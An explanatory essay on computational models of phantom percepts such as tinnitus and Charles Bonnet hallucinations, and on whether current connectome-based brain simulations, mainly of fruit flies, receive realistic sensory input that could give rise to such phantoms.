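With normal hearing, the cell receives 5 spikes a second from spontaneous firing and an average of 15 from sound. With a gain of 1, its output is 1 × (5 + 15) = 20 on average and 5 in silence. Hearing loss cuts the sound-driven input to 3, so the average output falls to 8. To restore it to 20, the gain has to rise to 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5. But the gain also multiplies the spontaneous input, so the output in silence becomes 2.5 × 5 = 12.5. Later stages of the auditory system then receive 2.5 times their usual signal in silence, which they might process as a sound.

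| Illustrative case | Spontaneous input | Sound-driven input | Gain | Average output | Output in silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy hearing | 5 | 15 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Hearing loss, before the gain changes | 5 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Hearing loss, after the gain changes | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Both inputs halved, after the gain changes | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2 | 20 | 5 |
| Both inputs zero | 0 | 0 | Any | 0 | 0 |

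The fourth row shows that losing input does not always produce a phantom. If spontaneous and sound-driven input shrink by the same proportion, the higher gain restores both to normal. In Schaette and Kempter's model this happens when inner hair cells die, because each nerve fibre contacts only one inner hair cell and loses all its input when that cell dies. A phantom appears when sound-driven input falls by more than spontaneous input.

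Outer hair cells amplify faint sounds inside the cochlea. Losing all of them makes the nerve about 60 decibels less sensitive without changing its resting rate. According to the model's equations, the nerve's average rate falls from about 145 to 71 spikes a second, with a resting rate of 50. The model's brainstem cell then needs a gain of about 2.2, which roughly doubles its firing in silence.

If salicylate, the aspirin ingredient that can cause temporary tinnitus, lowers only the resting rate of the nerve, the same arithmetic predicts less output in silence than in health. Lowering the resting rate from 5 to 2 in the example reduces the average input to 17 and raises the gain to about 1.18, so the output in silence is about 2.4. Either the drug also weakens responses to sound, or the tinnitus it causes has a different origin.

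If both inputs are zero, they stay zero at any gain, so a phantom would need another source of activity. Schaette and Kempter include one by giving the brainstem cell a steady input from outside the auditory system. In healthy hearing, the cell's firing threshold cancels this input exactly. But the rising gain amplifies every input to the cell. At a gain of 3, a steady input of 20 spikes a second becomes 60, the threshold subtracts 20, and the cell fires about 40 times a second with no signal from the ear. This could explain why tinnitus sometimes persists after the auditory nerve is cut.

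Schaette and Kempter built their model with a rule that restores average activity. Extra firing in silence emerged from this rule, as did a pattern across frequencies that resembles recordings from animals with damaged hearing. The model calculates only the final gain, so it cannot predict how long a phantom takes to develop.

Schaette and colleagues later applied a more detailed version of the model, with inhibitory cells, to their earplug experiment. They simulated the plug by making the auditory nerve respond only to louder sounds. The model's brainstem became overactive at high frequencies, roughly where the volunteers heard phantom sounds, and returned to normal when the simulated plug came out. But the model predicts extra activity in everyone who wears a plug, and some volunteers heard nothing, so something besides the brainstem's firing rate must affect whether a person hears a phantom.

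### Other models of tinnitus

*Modelling homeostatic plasticity in the auditory cortex* (2023) applies the same idea to the cortex instead of the brainstem. It uses a Wilson-Cowan model, which tracks the average activity of groups of excitatory and inhibitory cells rather than individual spikes. The model includes hearing loss and homeostatic plasticity. In the frequency channels that had lost input, both spontaneous activity and responses to sound rose. The simulated cortex also became noisier, and its activity began to vary in patterns across space and time.

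Brain scans could in principle detect such changes, which makes the model easier to test than one of single cells. But researchers have proposed the same changes as signs of tinnitus, of hearing loss without tinnitus, and of hyperacusis. The model therefore doesn't distinguish people who hear a phantom sound from people who only have hearing loss. Studies of raised gain in people have the same problem.

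Krauss, Tziridis and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Resonance Controlled Upregulation of Internal Noise after Hearing Loss*, propose that the auditory system adds noise after hearing loss instead of turning up its gain. A little noise can make a faint signal detectable by occasionally pushing it over a cell's firing threshold, an effect called stochastic resonance. On this view, tinnitus is a side effect of recovering faint sounds. *Tinnitus-like "hallucinations" elicited by sensory deprivation* describes a network whose cells feed back on one another and which learns by maximising entropy, a measure of how varied its activity is. The network also developed activity like tinnitus after losing input. Since several different rules can produce a similar phantom, one model's success is only modest evidence that the brain uses its rule.

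### A network that learns to produce pictures

A gain model can explain a phantom tone but not a hallucinated carriage, because amplified noise has no content. In *Charles Bonnet Syndrome: Evidence for a Generative Model in the Cortex?*, Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013) wanted a model that could produce formed images, so they used a deep Boltzmann machine, an artificial neural network that learns to generate examples like those in its training set.

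The network has four layers of units, and each unit is either on or off. The bottom layer holds a small black-and-white picture, with one unit per pixel, and the three layers above it are hidden. Connections run both ways between neighbouring layers, and there are none within a layer. Each unit in the lower two hidden layers connects to a small patch of the layer below, while each unit in the top layer connects to the whole layer below.

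Units switch on at random, with a probability that depends on their input:

probability of being on = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

Here z is the unit's bias plus the sum of the connection strengths from the units that are on. The bias sets how easily the unit switches on by itself. With no input from other units, a bias of −4 gives a 2 per cent chance of being on, and −2 gives 12 per cent.

Because of this randomness, the network keeps moving between states, visiting some far more often than others depending on its connections and biases. In one phase of training, a picture fixes the bottom layer, and connections between units that are on together get stronger. In the other phase, the network runs freely, and connections between units that are on together get weaker. Once the two effects balance, the network's own activity has much the same structure as its activity in response to pictures.

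Reichert and colleagues trained one set of networks on 60,000 pictures of squares and triangles and another on 60,000 handwritten digits, both without labels. To see what the hidden layers represented, they used a copy of the network to convert hidden activity back into a picture. They then scored how well the picture matched a learned shape, or how confidently a classifier recognised it as a digit, with a maximum score of 1.

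### Removing the input

After training, the researchers let each hidden unit adjust its own excitability:

change in bias = rate × (target activity − current activity)

Each unit's target is its average activity in response to the training pictures. A unit that falls below its target becomes easier to switch on, and one that rises above it becomes harder to switch on. The connections, which hold what the network has learned, stay the same.

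This rule is useful when the input is only damaged. Reichert and colleagues turned 65 per cent of the pixels black, which reduced both the activity in the hidden layers and the network's ability to represent the objects. As the units adjusted, activity returned to normal and a classifier could again recognise the objects almost as well as in undamaged pictures.

Next, they made the picture completely blank and kept it that way. The blank stands for an early visual area with no activity, since, as they point out, seeing black is different from not seeing. At first the hidden layers also represented nothing. Their units kept adjusting with no visible result for some time, and then well-formed shapes and digits appeared abruptly. Activity recovered faster from that point on.

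Once the units became excitable enough, they tended to switch on in combinations that form a digit, because the learned connections make those combinations much more likely than others. The rule itself doesn't involve digits, and the units could have regained their normal averages by firing in meaningless patterns. The pictures varied, as they do in patients. Most of the time the network produced a mixture of clear and poor images, some of which looked like blends of two digits.

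The network hallucinates with blank input because its units switch on at random, and a higher bias makes them more likely to do so. A gain only multiplies the input a unit receives. The tinnitus example had no random switching, so it had no source of activity when both inputs were zero.

The silent period resembles the delay between sight loss and the first hallucination. Reichert and colleagues compare it with cases of sudden sight loss in which hallucinations began after hours or days, about as long as homeostatic plasticity takes. But a simulation step doesn't correspond to any particular length of time, so the model supports the existence of a delay but provides little evidence about its length.

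### Noise, a single picture and partial loss

Hallucinations appeared sooner, and with less adjustment, when the picture contained random noise (one white pixel in ten) than when it was blank. Reichert and colleagues suggest that this could explain why hallucinations sometimes stop when patients lose their remaining sight. If cells can adjust only so far, they may need a little meaningless input to produce hallucinations. Doane's volunteers saw their images fade in darkness and return under uniform light, which loosely fits this idea, although uniform light isn't random noise.

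In the most surprising experiment, the researchers showed the network one intact picture from its training set and never changed it. The hidden layers represented the picture correctly at first, but later represented other objects. Total activity had started at or above its normal level, so a general lack of activity did not cause the change. Instead, the units that represented the picture were on too often and became less excitable, while the other units were on too rarely and became more excitable.

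The input was still reaching the hidden layers. When the researchers slightly increased the influence of lower layers on higher ones, the network represented the real picture again. They conclude that the lack of variety mattered more than the lack of signal, and say that researchers should test whether such monotony has a similar effect on people. Ordinary life is a poor test, because people with good sight move their eyes and see many different things in a day.

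When Reichert and colleagues blanked the top half of every picture, the network came to hallucinate shapes only in that half, much as patients often see things in the blind part of their visual field. Most of the shapes were small, whereas complete blindness had favoured large ones. The only large shape that still appeared was a triangle pointing down, most of which fits into the upper half. They predict from this that patients with smaller blind areas should see smaller objects. Testing this in patients would be a good check on the model, because nobody designed it to produce this result.

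The layers had different roles:

- A network trained without the top layer never learned whole objects, so it could not hallucinate them.
- With the first hidden layer switched off permanently, the remaining layers adjusted and still hallucinated.
- Switching off the first hidden layer briefly, in a network that already hallucinated, stopped the hallucinations.

Doctors have seen something like the third result in a patient whose hallucinations stopped temporarily after magnetic pulses to early visual areas. Early areas can therefore help sustain a hallucination, even if other areas could learn to produce one without them.

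The researchers also simulated drowsiness, when the brain has less acetylcholine and many patients hallucinate more. They assumed that low acetylcholine strengthens signals from higher layers relative to those from lower ones. They set acetylcholine low in half of the trials and high in the other half. In the early stages, the network hallucinated only when acetylcholine was low. Later, activity was about twice as high in the low trials as in the high ones, but the average stayed normal. So a partly adapted network can show no symptoms until a quick change in its state sets off a hallucination. This might explain why patients' hallucinations come and go while their eyes stay the same.

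### What the Boltzmann machine leaves out

Reichert and colleagues built the learning rule, the random units and the rule for adjusting excitability into their model. The formed images, the silent period and the match between the blind area and the hallucinated one emerged without being built in. But the network is far simpler than a visual cortex. It handles only tiny, still, black-and-white pictures, and its connections are equally strong in both directions, which isn't true of real brains.

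The model also doesn't explain why only a minority of patients hallucinate. Reichert and colleagues suggest that people differ in how far their cells can adapt, in their acetylcholine levels and in the kind of sight loss they have. This is plausible, but they did not simulate a population to see whether these differences would produce the observed proportion.

They argue that a visual hallucination must involve detailed internal information. A single unit that switches on for "dog" could not underlie the experience of seeing a dog, because it can't distinguish a dalmatian from a poodle. They call this requirement necessary but not sufficient, since a network could meet it and still have no experience. They do not claim that the network sees its digits.

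In their 2026 review, Altieri and Battaglini still treat this model as the main computational evidence on the syndrome. Tangtartharakul and colleagues propose replacing it with newer generative networks, such as variational autoencoders, but do not include a simulation. A variational autoencoder compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds pictures from such codes. The newer networks could learn from realistic colour photographs, so researchers could damage particular parts of them and compare the resulting images with patients' reports.

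### An extension to touch

Deistler, Yener and colleagues (2019), in *Tactile Hallucinations on Artificial Skin Induced by Homeostasis*, applied the method to a patch of robot skin with 18 sensor cells. They trained small Boltzmann machines on three touch patterns, each a triangle of three cells, and then gave the machines blank input. They scored how well the internal activity matched its closest learned pattern, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

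The score averaged 0.87 with a real pattern on the skin. With blank input it fell to 0.50, then rose to 0.72 after 2,000 small adjustments to the biases. The phantoms were less accurate than the network's response to real touch, and some were damaged versions of the triangles. A second way of wiring the network gave lower scores but a similar rise, from 0.42 to 0.62.

Deistler and colleagues also report that the networks that lost the most accuracy when the input went blank regained the most later, and they treat this as a finding about homeostasis. The link may be partly an artefact, because both the loss and the gain are measured from the same blank-input score. A network with an unusually low score would show a large loss and a large gain even if the two were otherwise unrelated.

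The extension shows that the mechanism is not specific to vision. The network has only three patterns to learn, so this is a much weaker test than the digits of whether a network can produce varied and complex phantoms.

### Weak evidence and strong expectations

Predictive accounts start from the brain's need to combine what it expects with what its senses report. If both estimates follow bell curves, the best combination is an average weighted by reliability:

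percept = (reliability of expectation × expected value + reliability of signal × signal value) ÷ (sum of the two reliabilities)

Reliability here, also called precision, is 1 divided by the variance, so a narrow bell curve counts for more than a wide one.

Suppose someone expects a brightness of 10 at some point in a scene, but the eye signals 0. If the expectation has a reliability of 1 and the signal a reliability of 9, the percept is (1 × 10 + 9 × 0) ÷ 10 = 1, close to the signal. If eye disease cuts the signal's reliability to 1, the percept becomes 5. If it cuts the reliability to 0, the percept is 10. Altieri and Battaglini's account of Charles Bonnet syndrome relies on this kind of shift toward expectation.

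A signal of zero has a very different effect in the formula than in the gain model. The person sees nothing if the brain treats a silent optic nerve as reliable evidence that nothing is there, but expectation fills the gap if the brain treats the silence as no evidence at all. The formula doesn't determine which would happen, because the reliabilities are inputs to it.

It also explains the content of hallucinations poorly. Lullin had no reason to expect a carriage in his apartment. Averaging a carriage with an empty room would also give a faint carriage, whereas some patients see sharp images. The Boltzmann machine can produce sharp images because it draws one whole picture at a time from what it has learned instead of averaging. It may also help explain unexpected images, since its pictures reflect everything it has learned, regardless of what is likely in a particular room.

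*An Integrative Tinnitus Model Based on Sensory Precision* proposes that the brain normally expects silence and mostly ignores spontaneous firing in the auditory pathway, which is a weak signal of sound. Tinnitus begins when the brain treats this signal as more reliable. The percept is the average of the expected loudness and the spontaneous signal, weighted by their reliability. For example, an expected loudness of 0 with a reliability of 9 and a spontaneous signal of 10 with a reliability of 1 give a percept of 1. If the signal's reliability rises to 9, the percept is 5.

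The person may then learn to expect the sound. Suppose the expected loudness moves to 5, still with a reliability of 9, and the signal's reliability drops back to 1. The percept is now (9 × 5 + 1 × 10) ÷ 10 = 5.5, so the tinnitus continues after its original cause has gone. Attention can also maintain the tinnitus. This account can explain why many people with hearing loss have no tinnitus, since their raised activity may never become reliable enough for them to hear a sound.

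These predictive accounts assume an expectation and a set of reliabilities, and the phantom follows mathematically from them. They are harder to test than the gain model because researchers can choose values that fit almost any result unless they measure the reliabilities independently. The formula also represents the percept only as a number, which doesn't show that anyone perceives anything.

### Which phantoms need ongoing plasticity

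In the gain model, the phantom needs plasticity to develop. If the gain stays at 1 after hearing loss, the output in silence stays at 5 and there is no phantom. Once the gain has risen, the phantom persists without plasticity. If a modeller fixes the gain at 2.5 and then restores normal hearing, the output is 2.5 × 20 = 50 on average and still 12.5 in silence. Removing the phantom would require plasticity, because only a change in gain could bring the output back to normal. A copy of the adapted cell would have the phantom from the start, even in software that allows no further change.

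The Boltzmann machine behaves similarly. It produces nothing from a blank picture until its units have adjusted their biases. It then hallucinates even with the biases fixed, as they were within each trial. A different kind of plasticity, in the connections between units, can end the hallucinations. When Reichert and colleagues let the network keep learning from blank or noisy pictures, its connections changed until it had learned to generate blankness and could no longer hallucinate.

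They suggest that such slow relearning could explain why Charles Bonnet syndrome sometimes fades. The relearning can't be fast or reliable in people, since most of those in Cox and ffytche's survey had hallucinated for at least five years. Patients with some remaining sight also still receive varied input, which might preserve what their visual cortex has learned.

Some phantoms need no plasticity at all. Tamekue, Prandi and Chitour (2022), in *Reproducing Sensory Induced Hallucinations via Neural Fields*, simulated the primary visual cortex as a sheet of cells with fixed connections. Activity at each point fades over time, spreads to its neighbours and responds to input:

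rate of change of activity = −fading + spread from neighbours + input

Without input, activity in the sheet dies out. But given a fan of rays with extra detail at the centre, the sheet adds concentric circles on top of the rays, which people also see when they look at such a figure. A plain fan produces no circles, as Tamekue and colleagues proved for sufficiently weak connections. Because the circles are a response to a real stimulus, they are closer to an illusion than to a phantom percept.

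The same kind of sheet can also produce patterns with no input. Earlier modellers had shown that if the connections are strong enough, the quiet state becomes unstable and stripes or spirals appear. Tamekue and colleagues set the connections at about a sixth of that critical strength to represent a normal brain. Plasticity can push a cortex past the critical point, but so could a drug or a badly chosen setting in a simulation.

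The speed at which some phantoms begin is further evidence that they don't always require plasticity. *A Unified Theory for the Development of Tinnitus Perception and Hyperacusis* points out that tinnitus can begin within seconds of a brief hearing loss, too soon for homeostatic plasticity or a rise in central gain to be the cause. The paper builds on an earlier model in which a feedback loop in the brainstem makes cells overactive. Fast phantoms might also come from a quick change in how much weight the brain gives a signal.

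| Phantom in the model | Plasticity needed to start it? | If plasticity then stops |
|---|---|---|
| Extra firing from raised gain, Schaette and Kempter | Yes, the gain has to rise | It continues, even if hearing returns |
| Formed pictures, Reichert and colleagues | Yes, units have to become more excitable | It continues while the input stays blank |
| Expectation outweighing a weak signal | No, if the brain quickly lowers the signal's reliability | It lasts until the signal becomes reliable again |
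| Tinnitus that the brain has learned to expect | No to start, but yes to outlast its cause | It continues |
| Circles added to a fan of rays, Tamekue and colleagues | No | It lasts as long as the person looks at the rays |
| Stripes or spirals in an overexcitable cortex | No, if the connections are already strong enough | It continues while they remain so |

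## What today's brain simulations receive as sensory input

The simulations closest to brain emulation copy their wiring from real animals, mostly fruit flies. In the best-known one, almost all sensory nerves carry no signal, each cell stays silent until a researcher stimulates part of the network, and the connections never change. The computer models that produced hallucinations needed a source of activity at rest, and most also needed cells that could adjust after losing input. A simulation with neither will stay silent without input regardless of what a real brain would do, so its silence is not evidence that an emulation would be free of phantom percepts.

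### How far brain emulation has come

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) calls a model a simulation if it only matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces what causes them, at a chosen level of detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. A language model can likewise describe phantom ringing in its ears because people have written about tinnitus, but an emulation should report ringing only if something in its simulated hearing pathway caused the report.

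The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly all of the brain's nerve cells, follow an accurate map of their connections, represent different cell types, treat each cell as at least a single point that adds up its inputs, and run at the timescale of spikes. In his own essay, Schons also asks for plasticity and modulating systems such as hormones. Neither list includes sensory input, so a model could meet the minimum with no activity in any sensory nerve. However, Zanichelli and colleagues do say that an emulation with a body needs to encode light, sound and signals such as hormones.

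The table shows how far researchers have got with four animals.

| Animal | Nerve cells | Map of the wiring | Simulations so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, from several animals | Brain, body and surroundings together, with basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for both sexes | Whole brain, with simplified cells |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Some regions, with up to hundreds of thousands of cells |
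| Human | About 86 billion | About 0.00007 per cent of the brain | Tests of computing power at close to human scale, with simplified cells |

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported an estimate that full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish could be three to eight years away. It put a human emulation a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of data a more fundamental problem than computing power, because researchers seldom have both a wiring map and activity recordings from the same animal.

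A wiring map also leaves out much of what determines how a brain behaves. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the map gives the number of connections between two cells but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells. A builder has to choose the missing values, often by adjusting them until the model's activity matches recordings from a living brain. These values matter for phantoms because, in the models of tinnitus and Charles Bonnet syndrome, the phantom came from a change in gain or excitability.

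That adjustment could itself create a phantom. Suppose the builder leaves the simulated ear silent while tuning the auditory cortex to fire as much as a real one. The cells would become more sensitive than normal, as they do after hearing loss. If the builder later connected a good simulated ear, the cortex would be too sensitive, and even the ear's resting signal might make it respond as if to sound. This is an inference from the gain models, not an experimental result, but it means an emulation can end up with raised gain even without plasticity of its own.

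### A fly brain that receives one taste

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) presents the fly brain model on which much later work depends. The model has 127,400 nerve cells, connected according to a map of a female fly's brain. An earlier model, described in *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, had 20,089 cells.

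Each cell in Shiu's model has a voltage, v, which starts at a resting level of −52 millivolts. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the cell fires a spike and returns to rest. Its input, g, jumps whenever a connected cell fires. Each synapse (a single point of contact between two cells) adds 0.275 millivolts to g if it is excitatory and subtracts the same amount if it is inhibitory. Between spikes, two equations apply:

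rate of change of v = (g − (v − resting level)) ÷ 20 milliseconds

rate of change of g = −g ÷ 5 milliseconds

If g is zero and v is at its resting level, both rates are zero, so neither variable changes. According to these equations, a resting cell fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses become active at once, or if a smaller number keep firing rapidly. A network of such cells that starts at rest stays silent until someone stimulates it.

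To simulate the taste of sugar, Shiu and colleagues sent randomly timed spikes to the model fly's sugar-sensing cells, usually on one side only, at average rates from 10 to 200 a second. The input was still meaningful, despite its random timing, because it went only to cells that signal sugar. At the highest rate, 455 cells in the whole brain fired, and more than 99 per cent stayed silent. The sensory cells for sight, smell and hearing received no input.

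The model still did well in Shiu and colleagues' tests. Sugar input activated the motor cells that extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, and bitter input suppressed them. The main motor cell responded in every simulation with the correct wiring, but in only 1 of 100 when the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths. Of the 164 predictions they could check against real flies, 91 per cent were right. The figure falls to 84 per cent without one large experiment in which correct predictions were easier because most cell types did nothing.

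The model's silence at rest caused some of its errors. In a living fly, stimulating a certain type of cell makes the proboscis extend, but in the model it does not. Shiu and colleagues suspect that this cell inhibits a second cell, which normally holds back the feeding pathway. In a real brain the second cell would be firing at rest, so inhibiting it would release the pathway, but in the model it is already silent and inhibiting it changes nothing.

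The same limitation would prevent some phantoms from appearing in a simulation. A real brain that loses input may also lose some inhibition, which would let other cells fire more, but a model whose cells are all silent has no inhibition to lose. It also can't represent the difference between darkness and a cut nerve, because without resting activity the input is all zeros in both cases.

The value of 0.275 millivolts works like a gain control for the whole brain. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only this number themselves, choosing it so that strong sugar input would produce about 80 per cent of the motor cell's maximum firing. When they tried values 30 per cent higher and lower, accuracy fell slightly, to 88 and 85 per cent, and with the lower value the taste of water largely failed to activate the motor cell. Changing the value altered the response to a taste, but it could not have produced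 a phantom at rest, because the cells then have no input to amplify.

The model also lacks plasticity, so each connection keeps the strength that the map gives it. It leaves out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how cells respond when an animal is hungry or tired, so it has no equivalent of the drowsiness that makes many patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome hallucinate more.

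### The virtual fly with a body

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean itself and then ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's own explanation, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes a more modest claim. The team, which includes Shiu, joined his brain model to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds the program passes sensory events to the brain model, calculates its response, moves the body and works out what the fly senses next.

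The senses work as follows:

- **Taste:** when a leg or the proboscis touches virtual food, the program activates the matching taste cells.
- **Touch:** "virtual dust" on the fly activates cells in the antennae that normally detect movement, and these set off grooming.
- **Sight:** a separate model, by Lappalainen and colleagues, calculates how the fly's visual cells would respond to the virtual scene. The program copies the result into the corresponding cells of the brain model.

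This is a large improvement on a single taste, because the fly's movements now change what it senses. Held and Hein's kittens needed that link to learn to use their sight. But the virtual fly can't learn from it because, according to Eon Systems, learning and plasticity are largely missing. Hunger, tiredness and other internal states are largely missing too, so the same input has much the same effect every time.

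Developers also have to decide how strongly each event should stimulate each cell. Eon Systems says it chose these values by hand, somewhat arbitrarily. If a value is too high, the brain model might receive a faint taste as an intense one, which would be closer to an illusion than to a phantom. The model's responses can't be compared with those of the fly that supplied the wiring map, because that fly is dead and nobody recorded its responses to sugar or dust.

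Sight has little effect on what the virtual fly does, and Eon Systems calls the visual activity somewhat "decorative". In the brain model without a body, activating the cells that respond to a looming object also activates cells involved in escape, but the team has not yet given the body an escape behaviour. So if the visual part of the brain model produced something like a phantom predator, the body would keep walking towards its food rather than try to escape.

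The critique *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the brain model contributes much less to the fly's behavior than the video suggests. The model switches on "walk", "turn", "groom" or "feed", and ready-made controllers in the simulated body produce the movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 cells in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn such commands into leg movements. The critique argues that a short script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and produce much the same video.

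Andregg replied that uploading comes in levels. The critics answer that any model using a wiring map would then count as a partial upload, including the one Shiu had published two years earlier. They are right that natural behaviour is weak evidence of uploading, and their point also applies to phantoms. Normal walking and eating doesn't show that the brain driving the body has suitable input, because the controllers would make the body walk normally anyway.

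The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems wants to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million cells within two years, and that it had not released the code connecting the fly's brain to its body. Outsiders therefore could not check how the program supplies sensory input. Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, owns part of the company.

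### Doom, tones and bitcoin

On 3 September 2026, Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a wiring map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Janelia had first presented the map a year earlier in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (HHMI Janelia, 2025). *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that the map has over 166,000 cells and 125 million connections and includes the ventral nerve cord. Researchers can follow a signal from the eyes, antennae or hearing organs to the cells that drive the muscles. The map therefore fills one of the main gaps in the Eon fly, though it adds no information about how strong each connection is.

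Within three days, Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, had connected a simulation based on the map to Doom, a 1993 shooting game. According to *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, an article on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, the program turns each frame of the game into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals for the simulated light-sensitive cells. It then converts activity elsewhere in the network into moving, turning and shooting.

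A simulated fly brain connected to Doom clearly receives mismatched input. The picture has a pattern and changes when the player moves, but its designers drew it for people looking at a flat screen. Nothing in a fly's life resembles a corridor that slides past when the activity of its nerve cells happens to trigger a button press. Qubit's *Hát persze, hogy már rá is csatlakoztatták egy muslica agyát a Doomra* (2026), a Hungarian news article, points out that in every such project the developer invents how sensory information enters the network.

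Wormuth's simulation does include some plasticity. Gizmodo (2026) quotes him as saying that damage in the game stimulates two cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning. PlayGround.ru describes this stimulus as a punishment that changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections to a cell in the fly's memory centre. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, says instead that killing an enemy triggers the dopamine, but Wormuth's own post is the better source on his program.

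This is far less plasticity than a patient needs to get used to a cochlear implant. Only about 0.003 per cent of the connections can change, and the reported changes all affect connections to that one memory cell. So the visual cells have no obvious way to adapt to Doom's pictures, or to become more excitable when the screen goes blank. Wormuth himself says there is no evidence so far that the simulation learns to survive longer. An earlier version failed tests of simple conditioning, in which an animal learns to connect a signal with a punishment.

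Other developers soon made up their own inputs. One simulated fly struck the poses of the song "YMCA" in response to four tones, a rare use of sound as input. Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) mentions versions for Super Mario 64, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Wormuth also gave a simulated fly 100 dollars to trade in bitcoin, and split a picture of the price chart between its two eyes. La Nación's *Crearon la versión digital del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reports that profits activated 15 reward cells and losses activated two cells for unpleasant events. The fly was a dollar ahead after a day, which is not evidence of skill because random trades could do as well.

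Leong takes the games as a sign that a mapped brain can process arbitrary sensory data and produce useful decisions. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and disagrees. He writes that most of them lack a complete loop from sensing to moving. The Beat Saber simulation was overtrained on one song, failed on others and made little use of its visual input. Some projects train a flexible program on top of the fly's wiring, and others change the wiring during training until the output is right. In both cases success at the game comes mostly from the training, so it is not evidence that the simulated fly perceives the game.

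It is hard to learn anything about perception, accurate or false, from these simulations. If a simulated fly turns when there is nothing to turn towards, the cause could be activity in its visual cells, the trained program that reads them, or a badly chosen rule for turning nerve activity into button presses. In one video, the video game character Mario keeps running into walls, probably for a similarly mundane reason.

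Some people who watched were uneasy, and one commenter compared the experiments to torture. Another developer felt sorry for the flies and built them a virtual heaven with meadows and fruit trees. Mineault and Qubit both say firmly that no conscious creature is suffering. Qubit's stronger argument is that the models reproduce only a fraction of what real nerve cells do. Qubit also argues that a wiring map shows how cells connect and not what happens in a working brain, but that isn't quite enough, because these programs calculate activity from the map.

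### Random background in mouse and rat cortex

When researchers simulate a piece of mammalian cortex, each cell lacks many of the connections it would normally receive from the senses and from other parts of the cortex. If nothing replaces them, the cells get far too little input, so most modellers add random activity or a steady current.

Potjans and Diesmann (2014), in *The Cell-Type Specific Cortical Microcircuit*, simulated about 77,000 cells, roughly the number beneath one square millimetre of cortex. Each cell has between 1,500 and 2,900 imaginary connections from outside, which each deliver an average of 8 random spikes a second, for a total of 12,000 to 23,200 per cell. The cells are of the same simple type as the fly's, so without this background a network that started at rest would never fire.

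The Allen Institute's model of a column in the mouse visual cortex has about 230,000 cells and comes closer to having a sense organ. In the version Billeh and colleagues published in 2020, a simulated thalamus converts pictures and films into spikes, much as the real thalamus relays signals from the eye. A separate random source, firing about 1,000 times a second, stands in for the rest of the brain. The model receives visual input but has no hearing, touch or eye movements of its own.

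The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort, built a detailed model of about 31,000 cells from the part of a young rat's cortex that handles touch. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, Markram and colleagues (2015) made the cells active without any sensory input by pushing their voltage closer to the firing threshold. When the simulated level of calcium around the cells was high, the whole network fired in synchronised bursts, and at lower levels, closer to those in a living brain, the cells fired irregularly. The wiring was identical in both cases, so whether a network without sensory input fires in bursts or irregularly can depend on a setting that a wiring map doesn't contain.

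These cortical models are better candidates for phantoms than the fly model because their random background spikes could play the same role as the steady outside input in the gain model of tinnitus. If a modeller added homeostatic plasticity to such a network and then removed its thalamus, the cells would become more sensitive to the background spikes, and the network might start to fire in patterns that normally represent a stimulus.

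The background input usually stands in for ordinary signals from the rest of the brain, and the modeller sets its strength so that the cells fire at realistic rates. By itself it is no more a sign of hallucination than the resting firing of a healthy auditory nerve. It becomes a concern if someone connects the piece of cortex to other simulated regions without turning the background down, because the cells would then receive both the signals from those regions and the substitute for them.

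### How long simulations run, and whether anyone has looked for phantoms

Most of the phantoms in models depend on homeostatic plasticity, which is slow, so the length of simulated time matters. In Shiu's experiments, the researchers simulated 1,000 milliseconds per run and repeated each run 30 times. The network started afresh each time, so nothing could carry over from one run to the next.

Longer runs are limited mainly by computing time. One simulated second of Shiu's fly brain took about five minutes on one processor thread, so a simulated day would take 300 days. Newer software is far faster. Zanichelli and colleagues write that a single graphics processor can now simulate an insect-sized nervous system, and PlayGround.ru reports that the Minecraft version runs one fly in real time on a machine with at least eight processor cores. Wormuth streams his Doom simulation around the clock.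 Simulating a fly for a week in a blank virtual world would therefore be feasible, but it would be no more informative than a one-second run unless the model included a rule that lets the cells adjust.

The study closest to a search for phantoms seems to be one that simulated the smaller fly model, with 20,089 cells, at rest. It compared the real wiring with a version in which each cell's connections were shuffled. The shuffled network had seizure-like activity under conditions in which the real wiring stayed stable. The study tested the network's stability and did not test whether its activity resembled a sight or a taste. Shiu and colleagues and Eon Systems both report responses to stimulation, but neither describes depriving a simulated fly of its usual input to see what its brain does.

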